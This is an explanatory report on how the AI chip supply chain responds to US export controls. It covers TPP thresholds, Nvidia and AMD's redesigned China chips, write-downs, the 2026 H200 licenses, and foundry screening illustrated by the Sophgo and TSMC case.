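# How chip supply chains respond to export controls and other hardware-based AI governance measures

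## How AI chips reach their users, and what governments control

Export controls on AI chips are legal limits on who may buy, receive or use the processors that train and run large AI models. The United States has imposed the most far-reaching controls since October 2022, mainly against China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. BIS justifies them on military grounds, saying that models trained on advanced chips can help China design weapons, plan operations and run surveillance. The Netherlands and Japan restrict sales of chipmaking machines, and Chinese authorities have told their own companies not to buy some of the Nvidia chips that the US government was willing to let them have.

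Almost every hardware-based AI governance measure, including export controls, starts as a duty on a company, usually a seller and often one several steps removed from the buyer the government has in mind. Foundries, memory makers, packaging firms, server builders, resellers and cloud companies stand between the two, and each has costs to cover and customers to keep. A control's effect depends a good deal on how these firms respond to it.

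### From design to data center

Nvidia's H100 is a convenient chip to trace through the supply chain. It is an AI accelerator, a processor that does enormous numbers of multiplications at once. Nvidia announced it in 2022 and has since released faster chips, but analysts still measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same amount.

Nvidia designs the H100 but owns no chip factory. Its engineers use specialist software to arrange the chip's transistors, about 80 billion of them, in a set of design files. Most such software comes from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, which all do much of their development in the United States. AMD is Nvidia's main rival in accelerators for general sale. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centers, Google with help from Broadcom. Huawei is the leading Chinese designer.

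Nvidia sends the files to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. The foundry for the H100, and for most other leading accelerators outside China, is TSMC of Taiwan. TSMC takes months to build up the circuit in layers on a silicon wafer, and each wafer yields a few dozen dies, the rectangles that hold one processor each. Samsung and Intel also run advanced production lines but have won far less of this business. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands builds. Much of the remaining equipment comes from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, has to work without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines.

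A processor this fast would sit idle most of the time if it had to wait for ordinary memory, so it needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. The standard H100 has 80 gigabytes of it.

Advanced packaging then joins the die and the memory stacks closely enough for data to pass between them at full speed. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, the processor and memory sit side by side on a thin slab of silicon full of fine wiring, which sits on a base that connects to the rest of the system. TSMC does most of this work for AI chips itself. Specialist packaging firms, called OSATs (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test), do some of it, along with the final testing of many other chips. The largest are ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States.

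More companies become involved after the chips are packaged. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron put the chips on boards, typically eight H100s to a server, and add processors, networking, power supplies and cooling. Dell, Super Micro, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Lenovo sell servers under their own names. The largest cloud companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle) order in bulk and more or less directly, while smaller customers buy from the many distributors and resellers. The company that owns a chip is often not the one that uses it. Cloud companies rent out computing power over a network, so a developer in one country can train a model on chips in another without taking possession of them.

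### Why a few firms at the top give governments leverage

A license requirement works best when the regulator can identify every firm it binds, inspect their books and threaten them with a serious loss. This is roughly the case for TSMC, ASML and the three memory makers. Each has a large lawful business to protect and relies on American tools, software or customers, and a buyer they refuse has almost no other supplier. None of this is true of a small, recently registered reseller, whose owners can open another company if BIS shuts it down.

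Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, makes the more general case for controlling chips in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Ansari argues that computing power is detectable, because large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity; excludable, because a government can keep chips from a buyer; and quantifiable, because operations can be counted. Data and algorithms are much harder to govern in all three respects. But Ansari also points out that export controls depend on abilities the controls themselves don't supply: checking who uses the chips and for what after the sale, detecting chips rerouted through a third country, and stopping a restricted company from renting equivalent computing power or stockpiling weaker chips.

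So the leverage is strongest before the first sale and weakens with each later one. It may also weaken over time. Ansari expects manufacturing to become less concentrated during the years it would take to develop the more ambitious technical checks. *Ball game's over* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, goes further and argues that the controls have already pushed China into building a separate chip industry and made American firms lose that market permanently. How far Chinese production fills the gap depends on the volume and quality of its chips, not on the intention to fill it.

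### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

BIS needs a rule for deciding which chips are powerful enough to restrict. Since 2023 its main yardstick has been total processing performance (TPP). The definition comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

with the result added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. One such step multiplies two numbers and adds a third (A × B + C), and neural networks consist very largely of it. Makers' datasheets count the multiplication and the addition as two operations, which is where the 2 comes from, so in practice one can take the datasheet's figure for operations per second and multiply it by the bit length.

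The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Because the formula includes it, a maker can't change the result by quoting a different number format. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and its TPP is practically the same either way. Where formats give different values, BIS uses the highest. Nvidia also advertises about 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, twice the figure above, which assumes that the chip can skip over zeros in the data ("sparsity"). BIS excludes that gain and uses the lower, "dense" figure.

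The H100 has a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to stay under the limits, has a TPP of 296 × 8 = 2,368. Under the 2023 rule, data center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more need a license for China. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold, and the H20's is about half of it. By this measure, nearly seven H20s equal one H100.

| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Die area | Performance density |
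|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 | 814 mm² | 19.4 |
| H20 | 296 trillion | 2,368 | 814 mm² | 2.9 |

The last column shows performance density, which is TPP divided by the die area in square millimeters. BIS said it added this measure because designers could get around a threshold on TPP alone by splitting a chip into smaller ones. For example, a designer could split an H100 into four chips, each with a quarter of the silicon and a quarter of the computing power. Each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold, and a customer could buy all four to get the H100's computing power. But each would still have the H100's performance density of 19.4, and a data center chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 needs a license once its density reaches 5.92.

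A middle band covers data center chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. The 2023 rule allowed sales of these chips to China if the exporter notified BIS and the agency did not object within 25 days. The H20 narrowly misses both parts of the band, because its TPP is 32 points below the first part's minimum of 2,400 and its density of 2.9 is below the second part's minimum of 3.2.

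The density limit means that designing a chip to evade the controls can take much more silicon. To free one of those quarter-chips from the controls altogether, at an unchanged TPP of 3,958, the designer would have to spread it over nearly 2,500 mm², three times the area of an H100. Padding the package with cheap, older silicon would not help, because the area counts only if the die uses a modern, non-planar transistor design. Density no longer matters below a TPP of 1,600, however, so a designer could escape the controls by cutting the H100 into ten, but the buyer would then have to wire together ten times as many chips and lose speed in the traffic between them. To avoid restricting gaming hardware, BIS also excluded chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centers, as long as their TPP is under 4,800.

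A more serious weakness of TPP is that it measures only arithmetic. A model generating text often spends more time waiting for data from memory than calculating, and the H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100, at about 4 terabytes per second against 3.35. The H20 is therefore much more useful for running a finished model than its TPP, 15 percent of the H100's, would suggest. When BIS wrote new limits in January 2026, it capped memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

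### The other kinds of measure

BIS uses a threshold to determine which chips to control, but its power over chips made in a Taiwanese factory comes from the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad with US technology or tools. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, an article for companies that must comply, explains that the rule can cover goods that contain no American parts and never enter the country. It is enough that they were made using American design software or a machine of American design on the production line. Practically every advanced foundry uses both, so practically every advanced chip falls under the rule. A chip remains subject to US rules even after a firm in another country builds it into a server (National Law Review, 2026).

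Even when an item falls under US jurisdiction, whether its sale needs a license depends on the destination, the parties and the use. Destination is the simplest test. BIS sorts countries into groups, and China is in the group under a US arms embargo. A license application may face a "presumption of denial", which means it is usually refused, or "case-by-case review", which means officials weigh it before deciding.

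The Entity List names organizations to which nobody may send controlled goods without a license. BIS added 140 of them, mostly Chinese, in a single day in December 2024, and gave 16 listed organizations a special footnote that extends the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools meant for them, according to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*. BIS can use the list quickly, and a listing can do great damage to an established company. But BIS must first identify the company, and by then the goods may already have moved. US authorities spent more than two years investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had bought chips for a permitted destination and diverted them to China. BIS listed Megaspeed only in November 2026, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, and Nvidia says it had stopped supplying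 the company 17 months earlier.

End-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. A chip that can be shipped to Malaysia without a license for one purpose may need a license for another, if the seller knows or has reason to know of that purpose. The law therefore makes the seller do part of the investigating. A seller who asks fewer questions learns less, so BIS has over the years published "red flags" that a company must resolve before it ships. The newest control of this type concerns data centers abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

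Foundry rules apply at the narrowest point in the supply chain. A Chinese designer might order an advanced chip from TSMC through a front company and describe the chip as something harmless. Since January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) has required foundries and packaging firms to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise.

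A further group of measures would act on the chip itself rather than on companies and paperwork. Ansari counts 20 proposed mechanisms, which would monitor what a chip is doing, help its owner prove compliance, or enforce a limit directly, and grades each by how close it is to use. The easy ones use records that cloud companies already keep for billing. A tamper-resistant meter that counts a chip's operations is much further off. Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that another four years would pass before enough chips carried it. Location verification is closer to use. It checks roughly where a chip is from the chip's own signed responses, and Nvidia already offers customers a software version.

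### How the rules changed, 2022 to 2026

The thresholds and the list of countries have changed often, so chip designers have had to plan for rules that may not last as long as their chips.

- October 2022: BIS restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, of computers containing them, and of equipment for making advanced chips. A chip fell under the rule only if it was both powerful and had fast links to other chips, so Nvidia could go on selling versions with slower links.
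- October 2023: BIS dropped the link-speed test and added performance density, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) describes. It also extended licensing to many more countries, and to companies with headquarters in China wherever they operate.
- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world, along with the foundry rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule; the foundry rule stayed.
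- April to July 2025: The Commerce Department told Nvidia that it now needed a license to sell the H20 to China, and in July said it would grant such licenses. By then Chinese authorities were turning against the chip and told companies not to buy it.
- January 2026: BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which lets in Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The conditions, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), include testing by an independent US laboratory and a cap on shipments to China of half the volume sold to US users.
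- November 2026: BIS required licenses for chips going to foreign data centers that give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP, about 750 H100s. It also added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, tightened the foundry rule and formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives November 19 as the date it took effect.

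The entry for January 2026 shows that a change in the rules may reveal little about how chips move, because a delivery also requires a willing buyer and, in this case, a willing Chinese government. The Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data that a congressional committee released and Reuters reported. Yet Brookings found that by mid-May no H200s had been sold in China, because Beijing objected.

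After May 2025, the Diffusion Rule no longer applied in practice and nothing had replaced it, so companies in Singapore and several neighboring countries could buy advanced chips without a license, and Chinese firms could rent them. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the user.

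### Absorb, circumvent, pass through

Three words describe what firms and buyers do with a measure once it reaches them.

A firm absorbs a control when it bears the cost itself. After the Commerce Department restricted exports of the H20 chip in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off several billion dollars. It could not pass this cost on to anyone else, so its shareholders bore the loss.

Circumvention means the goods or the computing power reach the restricted buyer anyway. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of US technology to China, including servers containing Nvidia chips. But circumvention in this sense is not always a crime. In early 2026, a Chinese company could use chips it was not allowed to import by renting H100s in Singapore, in many cases without anyone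 breaking a rule that was clearly in force.

A firm passes a control through when it shifts the control's cost to someone else through the price. In a hypothetical example, the laboratory test that the January 2026 rule requires costs an exporter $100 per chip. If the exporter raises its price by $60 per chip, it passes through 60 percent of the cost and absorbs the other 40 percent.

Absorption and pass-through are shares of a monetary cost, and they add up to the whole of it. Circumvention is a quantity of chips or computing power, best stated in H100-equivalents, and it can occur with either. A smuggler who sells a server in Shenzhen for well above the American price has both circumvented the control and passed its cost on to the buyer. The scarcity premium is the extra that the buyer pays over the price where the chip is freely sold, and it can be large even when many chips get through.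 Absorption, pass-through and circumvention don't cover every outcome. A buyer may also go without or use a weaker Chinese chip, which is what the controls are meant to achieve.

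## Chip designers: redesigned products, licenses and write-downs

Nvidia responded to the October 2022 limits by offering China slightly different chips. It could do so within weeks because an export version can use the same silicon. A chip the size of an H100 nearly always has some flaws, so Nvidia builds in spare units and disables the faulty ones. It can disable working parts in much the same way to make an export version.

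### Slower links: the A800 and H800

The 2022 rule covered only chips with both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links able to move at least 600 gigabytes per second in and out of the chip. The A100, Nvidia's leading data center chip before the H100, had a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia slowed the links to 400 and sold the result in China as the A800. It did the same to the H100, cutting its links from 900 gigabytes per second to 400, and called that chip the H800. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, 2026) describes the silicon as basically identical to the original, though the H800 also lost performance on 64-bit numbers, which matter for physics simulations but hardly at all for AI.

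BIS set no limit on arithmetic performance for chips whose links were slow enough, so the H800 kept the H100's full TPP. The H800 was slower mainly in large training runs, where many chips work on one model and constantly exchange results. Good programmers could recover some of that speed. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s and, as Del Sozzo describes, changed how it split the work among them to compensate for the slower links.

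In October 2023, BIS removed the link-speed test and added the limit on performance density. Its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), said the limit would "preempt future workarounds". Removing the link-speed test was enough to bring the A800 and H800 under the controls, because both chips were already over the TPP threshold, although Export Compliance Daily reported that officials said the density limit would capture them. The density limit mattered more for Nvidia's later designs.

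### Less arithmetic, more memory: the H20 and MI308

Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. To get it just below the 2023 limits, Nvidia cut the H100's arithmetic performance by 85 percent, the only cut the limits required. BIS no longer limited link speed, so the H20 has the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second, more than twice the H800's speed. It also has more memory than the standard H100, 96 gigabytes instead of 80, and the memory is faster. AMD took a similar approach with the MI308, a version of its MI300X with much less arithmetic performance and a largely intact memory system.

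This time the US government imposed the restriction by letter instead of publishing a new threshold. On April 9, 2025, it told Nvidia that the H20, and any other chip matching its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two, now needed a license for export to China. The stated reason was a risk that Chinese buyers would use the chip in a supercomputer, and the requirement also covered AMD's MI308, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). Both companies had designed their chips to meet the published limits. In July the government reversed itself and said it would license both chips.

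### The B30A, a chip without a threshold

Nvidia then prepared the B30A, a cut-down chip from Blackwell, the generation after the H100's. According to press reports, it had one processor die instead of the two in the top model, the B300, and about half the computing power. The B300's TPP is 56,000. Half of that is still nearly six times the 4,800 threshold, so Nvidia could not have sold the B30A without a license.

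Nvidia developed the B30A, a downsized Blackwell chip for China, without knowing whether the US government would allow its sale. The Trump administration had hinted that it might allow a Blackwell chip 30 to 50 percent weaker than the original, but the White House refused the B30A in November 2025, according to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia's downsized AI chip*. Nvidia had already sent samples to some Chinese customers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the B30A would have been more than twice as powerful as Huawei's best chip. In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, an older chip that Nvidia had not weakened.

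| Chip | What the designer cut | What it kept or improved | What the US government did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Links, from 600 to 400 GB/s | The A100's arithmetic and memory | Dropped the link test in October 2023, so that TPP alone was enough to restrict it |
| H800 | Links, from 900 to 400 GB/s; 64-bit arithmetic | The H100's AI arithmetic and memory | The same |
| H20 | TPP, from 15,832 to 2,368 | The H100's link speed; more and faster memory | Required a license in April 2025, then agreed in July to grant licenses |
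| MI308 | Much of the MI300X's arithmetic | Most of its memory system | The same |
| B30A | About half the B300's computing power | Fast links and high-bandwidth memory | Refused it in November 2025 |

### Why designers improve whatever is not limited

When a rule limits only one property of a chip, the designer can keep that property under the limit and make the chip as useful as possible in other ways. How much of the lost usefulness the designer can recover depends on the customer's workload, because different workloads are limited by different parts of the chip.

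Suppose a customer runs a language model with 70 billion parameters, stored as 8-bit numbers, so that it takes up 70 gigabytes. To generate one token (a word or part of a word), the chip has to read nearly the whole model from memory. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, enough to do this about 57 times a second, while the H100 reads 3,350, enough for about 48. Each token also takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in total, and the H20 could do that arithmetic more than 2,000 times a second. Serving a single user therefore leaves nearly all of the H20's arithmetic capacity idle, so the 85 percent cut in that capacity doesn't slow generation.

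When a chip serves many users at once, arithmetic speed matters more, because the chip can read the model once and use it for all of them. The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 users. The H100 overtakes it at around 44 and can keep gaining until it is almost seven times as fast. These figures are ceilings and ignore the memory that each user's conversation takes up, but they show why the H20 can be excellent for some kinds of text generation and poor for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck.

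*Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) searched for the best chips that the rules would permit. Compared with an existing restricted chip, the best designs were 4 percent faster at reading a prompt, which is heavy on arithmetic, and 27 percent faster at generating the answer, which the rules constrain less. The paper also found that measures combining arithmetic with other chip features predicted real performance much more tightly than arithmetic alone, with a spread up to 42 times narrower.

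The problem grows with each generation of chips. Del Sozzo estimates that in Nvidia's top chips since 2007, 16-bit arithmetic speed has doubled every 1.3 years, but memory bandwidth only every 2.7 years. Memory bandwidth is increasingly the bottleneck, so a rule that limits only arithmetic speed restricts something many users have more of than they need.

It also makes the gap between American and Chinese buyers hard to state as one number. Del Sozzo compares the TPP of the best chip available in the United States, the B300, with that of the best exportable chip. The B300's TPP is 3.54 times as high under the 2022 rule, 23.6 times when the H20 was the best on offer, and 3.54 times again after the approval of the H200. The first and last figures match because the H800 and H200 both have the H100's TPP. But the B300's TPP of 56,000 comes from its speed on 4-bit numbers. A developer working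 in 8 bits would see a gap of about 15 times with the H20 and 2.3 times with the H200, and neither figure counts memory.

### What Nvidia and AMD absorbed

When the license requirement came in April 2025, Nvidia had large stocks of H20s and more on order. Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for excess inventory and purchase obligations. It had to settle these obligations to suppliers whether or not it could sell the chips. The Decoder (2025) reports that Nvidia's adjusted gross margin for the quarter was 61 percent, and that Nvidia said it would otherwise have been 71.3 percent. AMD told investors to expect charges of up to about $800 million on the MI308.

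Nvidia also lost sales. It sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect but could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose a further $8 billion in H20 revenue the next quarter, according to Alpha Spread's *Q1-2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Adding these lost sales to the $4.5 billion would count many chips twice, once at cost and once at their selling price, because Nvidia had already bought or ordered them.

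Nvidia recovered very little after the July reversal. It sold no H20s to China in the quarter to July 2025, although selling some of those chips elsewhere brought a benefit of $180 million, Fortune (2025) reported. Colette Kress, then the chief financial officer, said H20 sales could reach $2 billion to $5 billion in the following quarter if restrictions eased, according to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025), but Nvidia ultimately made about $60 million from the H20 licenses. The Chinese government was discouraging purchases, Nvidia had reportedly halted production, and the US government had asked for 15 percent of the revenue without publishing a rule to collect it.

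Nvidia took the write-down during a boom, and its revenue that quarter was still 69 percent higher than a year earlier.

### How other American suppliers fared

Most firms that lose a Chinese customer to export controls have no such boom to help them. Economists at the New York Fed, the Federal Reserve Board and the University of Massachusetts Amherst studied these firms in *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024). They matched every Chinese name that BIS had put on its Entity List and two related lists with a database of supplier relationships. They mainly compared American suppliers of companies on these lists with American firms of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China but had no customer on the lists. They tracked both groups from three years before a listing to three years after.

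To measure the effect on share prices, they studied 250 listings affecting 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022. They estimated how each supplier's shares would normally have moved with the market and compared that with the actual movement from ten days before the announcement to twenty days after. The shares fell about 2.5 percent relative to the estimate, a loss in market value of $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion in total.

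The suppliers' revenue also fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent relative to similar firms, while their investment did not change significantly. They did not find replacement customers at home or in allied countries within three years. They became more likely to drop Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, and took on fewer new ones. Crosignani and colleagues think the suppliers may have feared future controls or resale to a listed company. The listed Chinese companies found new Chinese suppliers and kept about the same number of suppliers overall.

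The study is good evidence that designers and other suppliers bear much of the cost of a control. But the $130 billion is a fall in market value, which reflects investors' expectations for many years ahead, including controls that BIS had not yet imposed, so it can't be treated as an annual cost or added to Nvidia's write-down. The study also concerns lists of named buyers, whereas a TPP threshold blocks sales of a product to a whole country but lets the designer sell a weaker one there. Its stock market data end in 2022, just as the chip thresholds began. The finding that suppliers could not replace lost customers is probably the least applicable to these thresholds, because demand for Nvidia's chips was strong elsewhere.

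### The January 2026 rule and the H200 licenses

In January 2026, after Nvidia and AMD had spent three years designing chips to fit export thresholds, BIS set new limits to fit existing chips. The limits are a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X is just under them, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000. Nvidia's H200 is well under them, with the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800.

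The conditions are much stricter than the limits. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, lists what an exporter has to certify or supply besides the laboratory test and the cap on volume:

- Enough of the product is available in the United States that sales to China will delay no American order, and making it will not take foundry capacity away from chips for American users.
- No military user or Entity List company will receive the chips or use them remotely, and the buyer will screen its own customers.
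- The application names any remote users based in China or six other countries, or owned by companies there, and describes the physical security at the buyer's site.

The cap, half of what American users receive, applies to each product separately. A chip made only for China would have no American sales, so its cap would be zero. A new chip like the H20 could not use this route, even if its design fitted the limits.

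The route also covers only exports from the United States. A shipment to China from a third country still faces a presumption of denial. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to import the chips into the United States, which incurs a 25 percent tariff, before sending them to China.

Companies applied to ship 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter, according to figures the House Foreign Affairs Committee published on November 19, 2026. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent by TPP and an MI325X as about 1.3, so the approved chips had at least the computing power of the same number of H100s. Many approvals were for 75,000 chips. Mathur (2026) reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that Nvidia could ship 75,000 each to Alibaba and Tencent, while AMD could ship 75,000 to Didi and similar numbers to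 subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. The repetition suggests that officials had limited how many chips each seller could ship to each buyer.

Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 percent, and all four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing", according to Outlook India (2026). The approvals show how heavily BIS's rule relies on what exporters and buyers certify, but they do not by themselves prove that BIS broke the rule, because the ban on military users depends on a separate definition in the export regulations.

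Far fewer chips were delivered than approved. Outlook India reports that about ten companies had clearance by May but none had received an H200. It also reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. The orders that Mathur lists appear as "not shipped" in the committee's records.

Kress, by then interim chief executive, told analysts on November 17 that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to October 25, 2026. On the same call she said the company was "no longer shipping" them, as The Business Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports. Nvidia shipped them during the quarter, mostly or entirely after Kessler's testimony, and had stopped by mid-November. The Hopper family includes the H100, H200 and H20, and Nvidia did not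 say how much of the $2.4 billion came from the H200, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) also notes.

The Standard's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* cites a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months, while some 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. The $2.4 billion can't have paid for many of those 600,000, because that would be $4,000 per chip and an H200 sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

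Nvidia's forecasts should be read with similar care. In August 2026 Nvidia assumed no revenue from data center processors in China for the coming quarter, but then sold $2.4 billion there, about 2 percent of its total revenue. The zero forecast had meant only that Nvidia was not counting on any sales. The November forecast again leaves out licensed Hopper products, but this time Nvidia has also said that it has stopped shipping them. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

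### Compliance or circumvention

Nvidia broke no rule by selling the A800, the H800 or, until April 2025, the H20, because each chip stayed below the exact numerical limits BIS had published. Defenders of these sales also argue that they serve American interests. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that Chinese developers should build on American technology because this would help make it the global standard. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, held that selling advanced chips to China discourages Huawei and others from redoubling their efforts to catch up, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump's green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025).

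Critics of the redesigned chips focus on what the buyer still gets. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls the redesigns before October 2023 "legal circumvention", which smuggling then replaced. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, argued in July 2025 that the H20 was better than anything Chinese firms could make in volume, especially in its memory. He cited reports that Tencent had trained a large model on H20s, probably with a cluster big enough to count as a supercomputer under US rules. He proposed instead a threshold that moves to stay just ahead of what China can produce itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*.

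How well the controls limited the computing power that reached Chinese buyers differs by chip. The H800 gave them all of the H100's AI arithmetic performance, so the critics are right that the 2022 rule missed its purpose. The H20 held back training a good deal, but text generation far less. The H200 is a different case because the US government chose to allow its sale at full performance.

The argument about keeping Chinese customers is harder to settle. The New York Fed study gives it some support, since Chinese companies that lost American suppliers turned to Chinese ones. But that does not show that companies which can still buy American chips will keep buying them. Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency official, called the idea of keeping China dependent through the H200 "a delusion", arguing that China will keep building its own industry whatever it is allowed to buy. The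 sales record of 2025 and 2026 tends to support his view. Washington licensed the H20 and then the H200, and both times the Chinese government held its companies back from buying.

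## Foundries and packaging firms: screening the customer behind the design

A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips can design its own and pay a foreign foundry to make them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists this as one of three ways Chinese companies could get restricted computing power before November 2026, along with renting it and diverting finished chips. The foundry has to work out what the chip is and who it is for.

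### What a foundry can and cannot see

When a design file arrives, the foundry knows which manufacturing process the customer has chosen, how large the die is, and whose name is on the contract. The foundry often doesn't know how fast the finished chip will run, whether it will be packaged with other dies, or who will own it a year later.

Examining a chip's design file more closely may not help a foundry. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in January 2025 that contracts can prohibit a foundry from analyzing a customer's confidential design, and that the file may not reliably show the chip's performance. For example, TPP depends partly on clock speed, and a customer can declare a lower speed than the chip will run at.

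Until 2025, a foundry could mostly rely on what the customer told it. In October 2023, BIS published a red flag that required foundries to investigate products with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM before shipping them. But BIS later found that chips with fewer transistors, which the red flag didn't cover, could also exceed the performance limits. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that foundries had great difficulty detecting false claims about a design.

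A foundry also has little commercial reason to investigate its customers more closely. It earns the same on a wafer wherever the chips end up, and it may lose the order if its questions uncover a problem. Designers give the foundry their most valuable secrets and expect it not to pry, so intrusive checks could worry honest customers too. The main financial reason to ask is the risk of a penalty, which depends on somebody discovering the violation.

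### Sophgo and the Ascend 910B

US rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. TSMC says it stopped all shipments to Huawei in mid-September of that year, Taiwan News reported. But in 2023 and 2024 TSMC made AI dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Two unnamed people told Reuters that Huawei had given Sophgo the design and Sophgo had passed it on to TSMC, according to TechSpot.

The link came to light in autumn 2024, when the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei accelerator card, the Atlas 300T A2. The card's Ascend 910B processor contained a die made by TSMC that matched the one TSMC had been making for Sophgo. heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei* reports that both sides deny that TSMC supplied Huawei through Sophgo. The die is strong evidence of where Huawei's processor came from, but it can't show what anyone at TSMC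 knew.

TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo after the discovery. In November 2024, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending Chinese customers any chips of 7 nanometers or finer that could be used for AI. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List two months later. TechInsights has since found TSMC-made components in Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 910C, along with parts from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025).

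TSMC reportedly made nearly 3 million of the matching dies (TelecomLead, *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei*). In a 2026 letter from the House Select Committee on China, Moolenaar cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the wafers were worth roughly $500 million. These estimates imply a price of about $170 per die, a small part of what a finished AI processor costs.

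The 910B performs roughly 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 5,120, a third of the H100's. Three million of them would equal nearly a million H100s, about as much computing power as all the Nvidia and AMD chips that BIS approved for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. This is an upper limit, because some dies fail during packaging and each working processor also needs scarce HBM. Still, a single customer with a false story may have obtained more computing power than most smugglers could move. Huawei has since relied on SMIC for new dies.

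### The penalty, and why it may not deter

In April 2025, two people familiar with the US investigation told Reuters that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle it (Claims Journal, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, 2025). The export rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, or $1 billion for $500 million of wafers.

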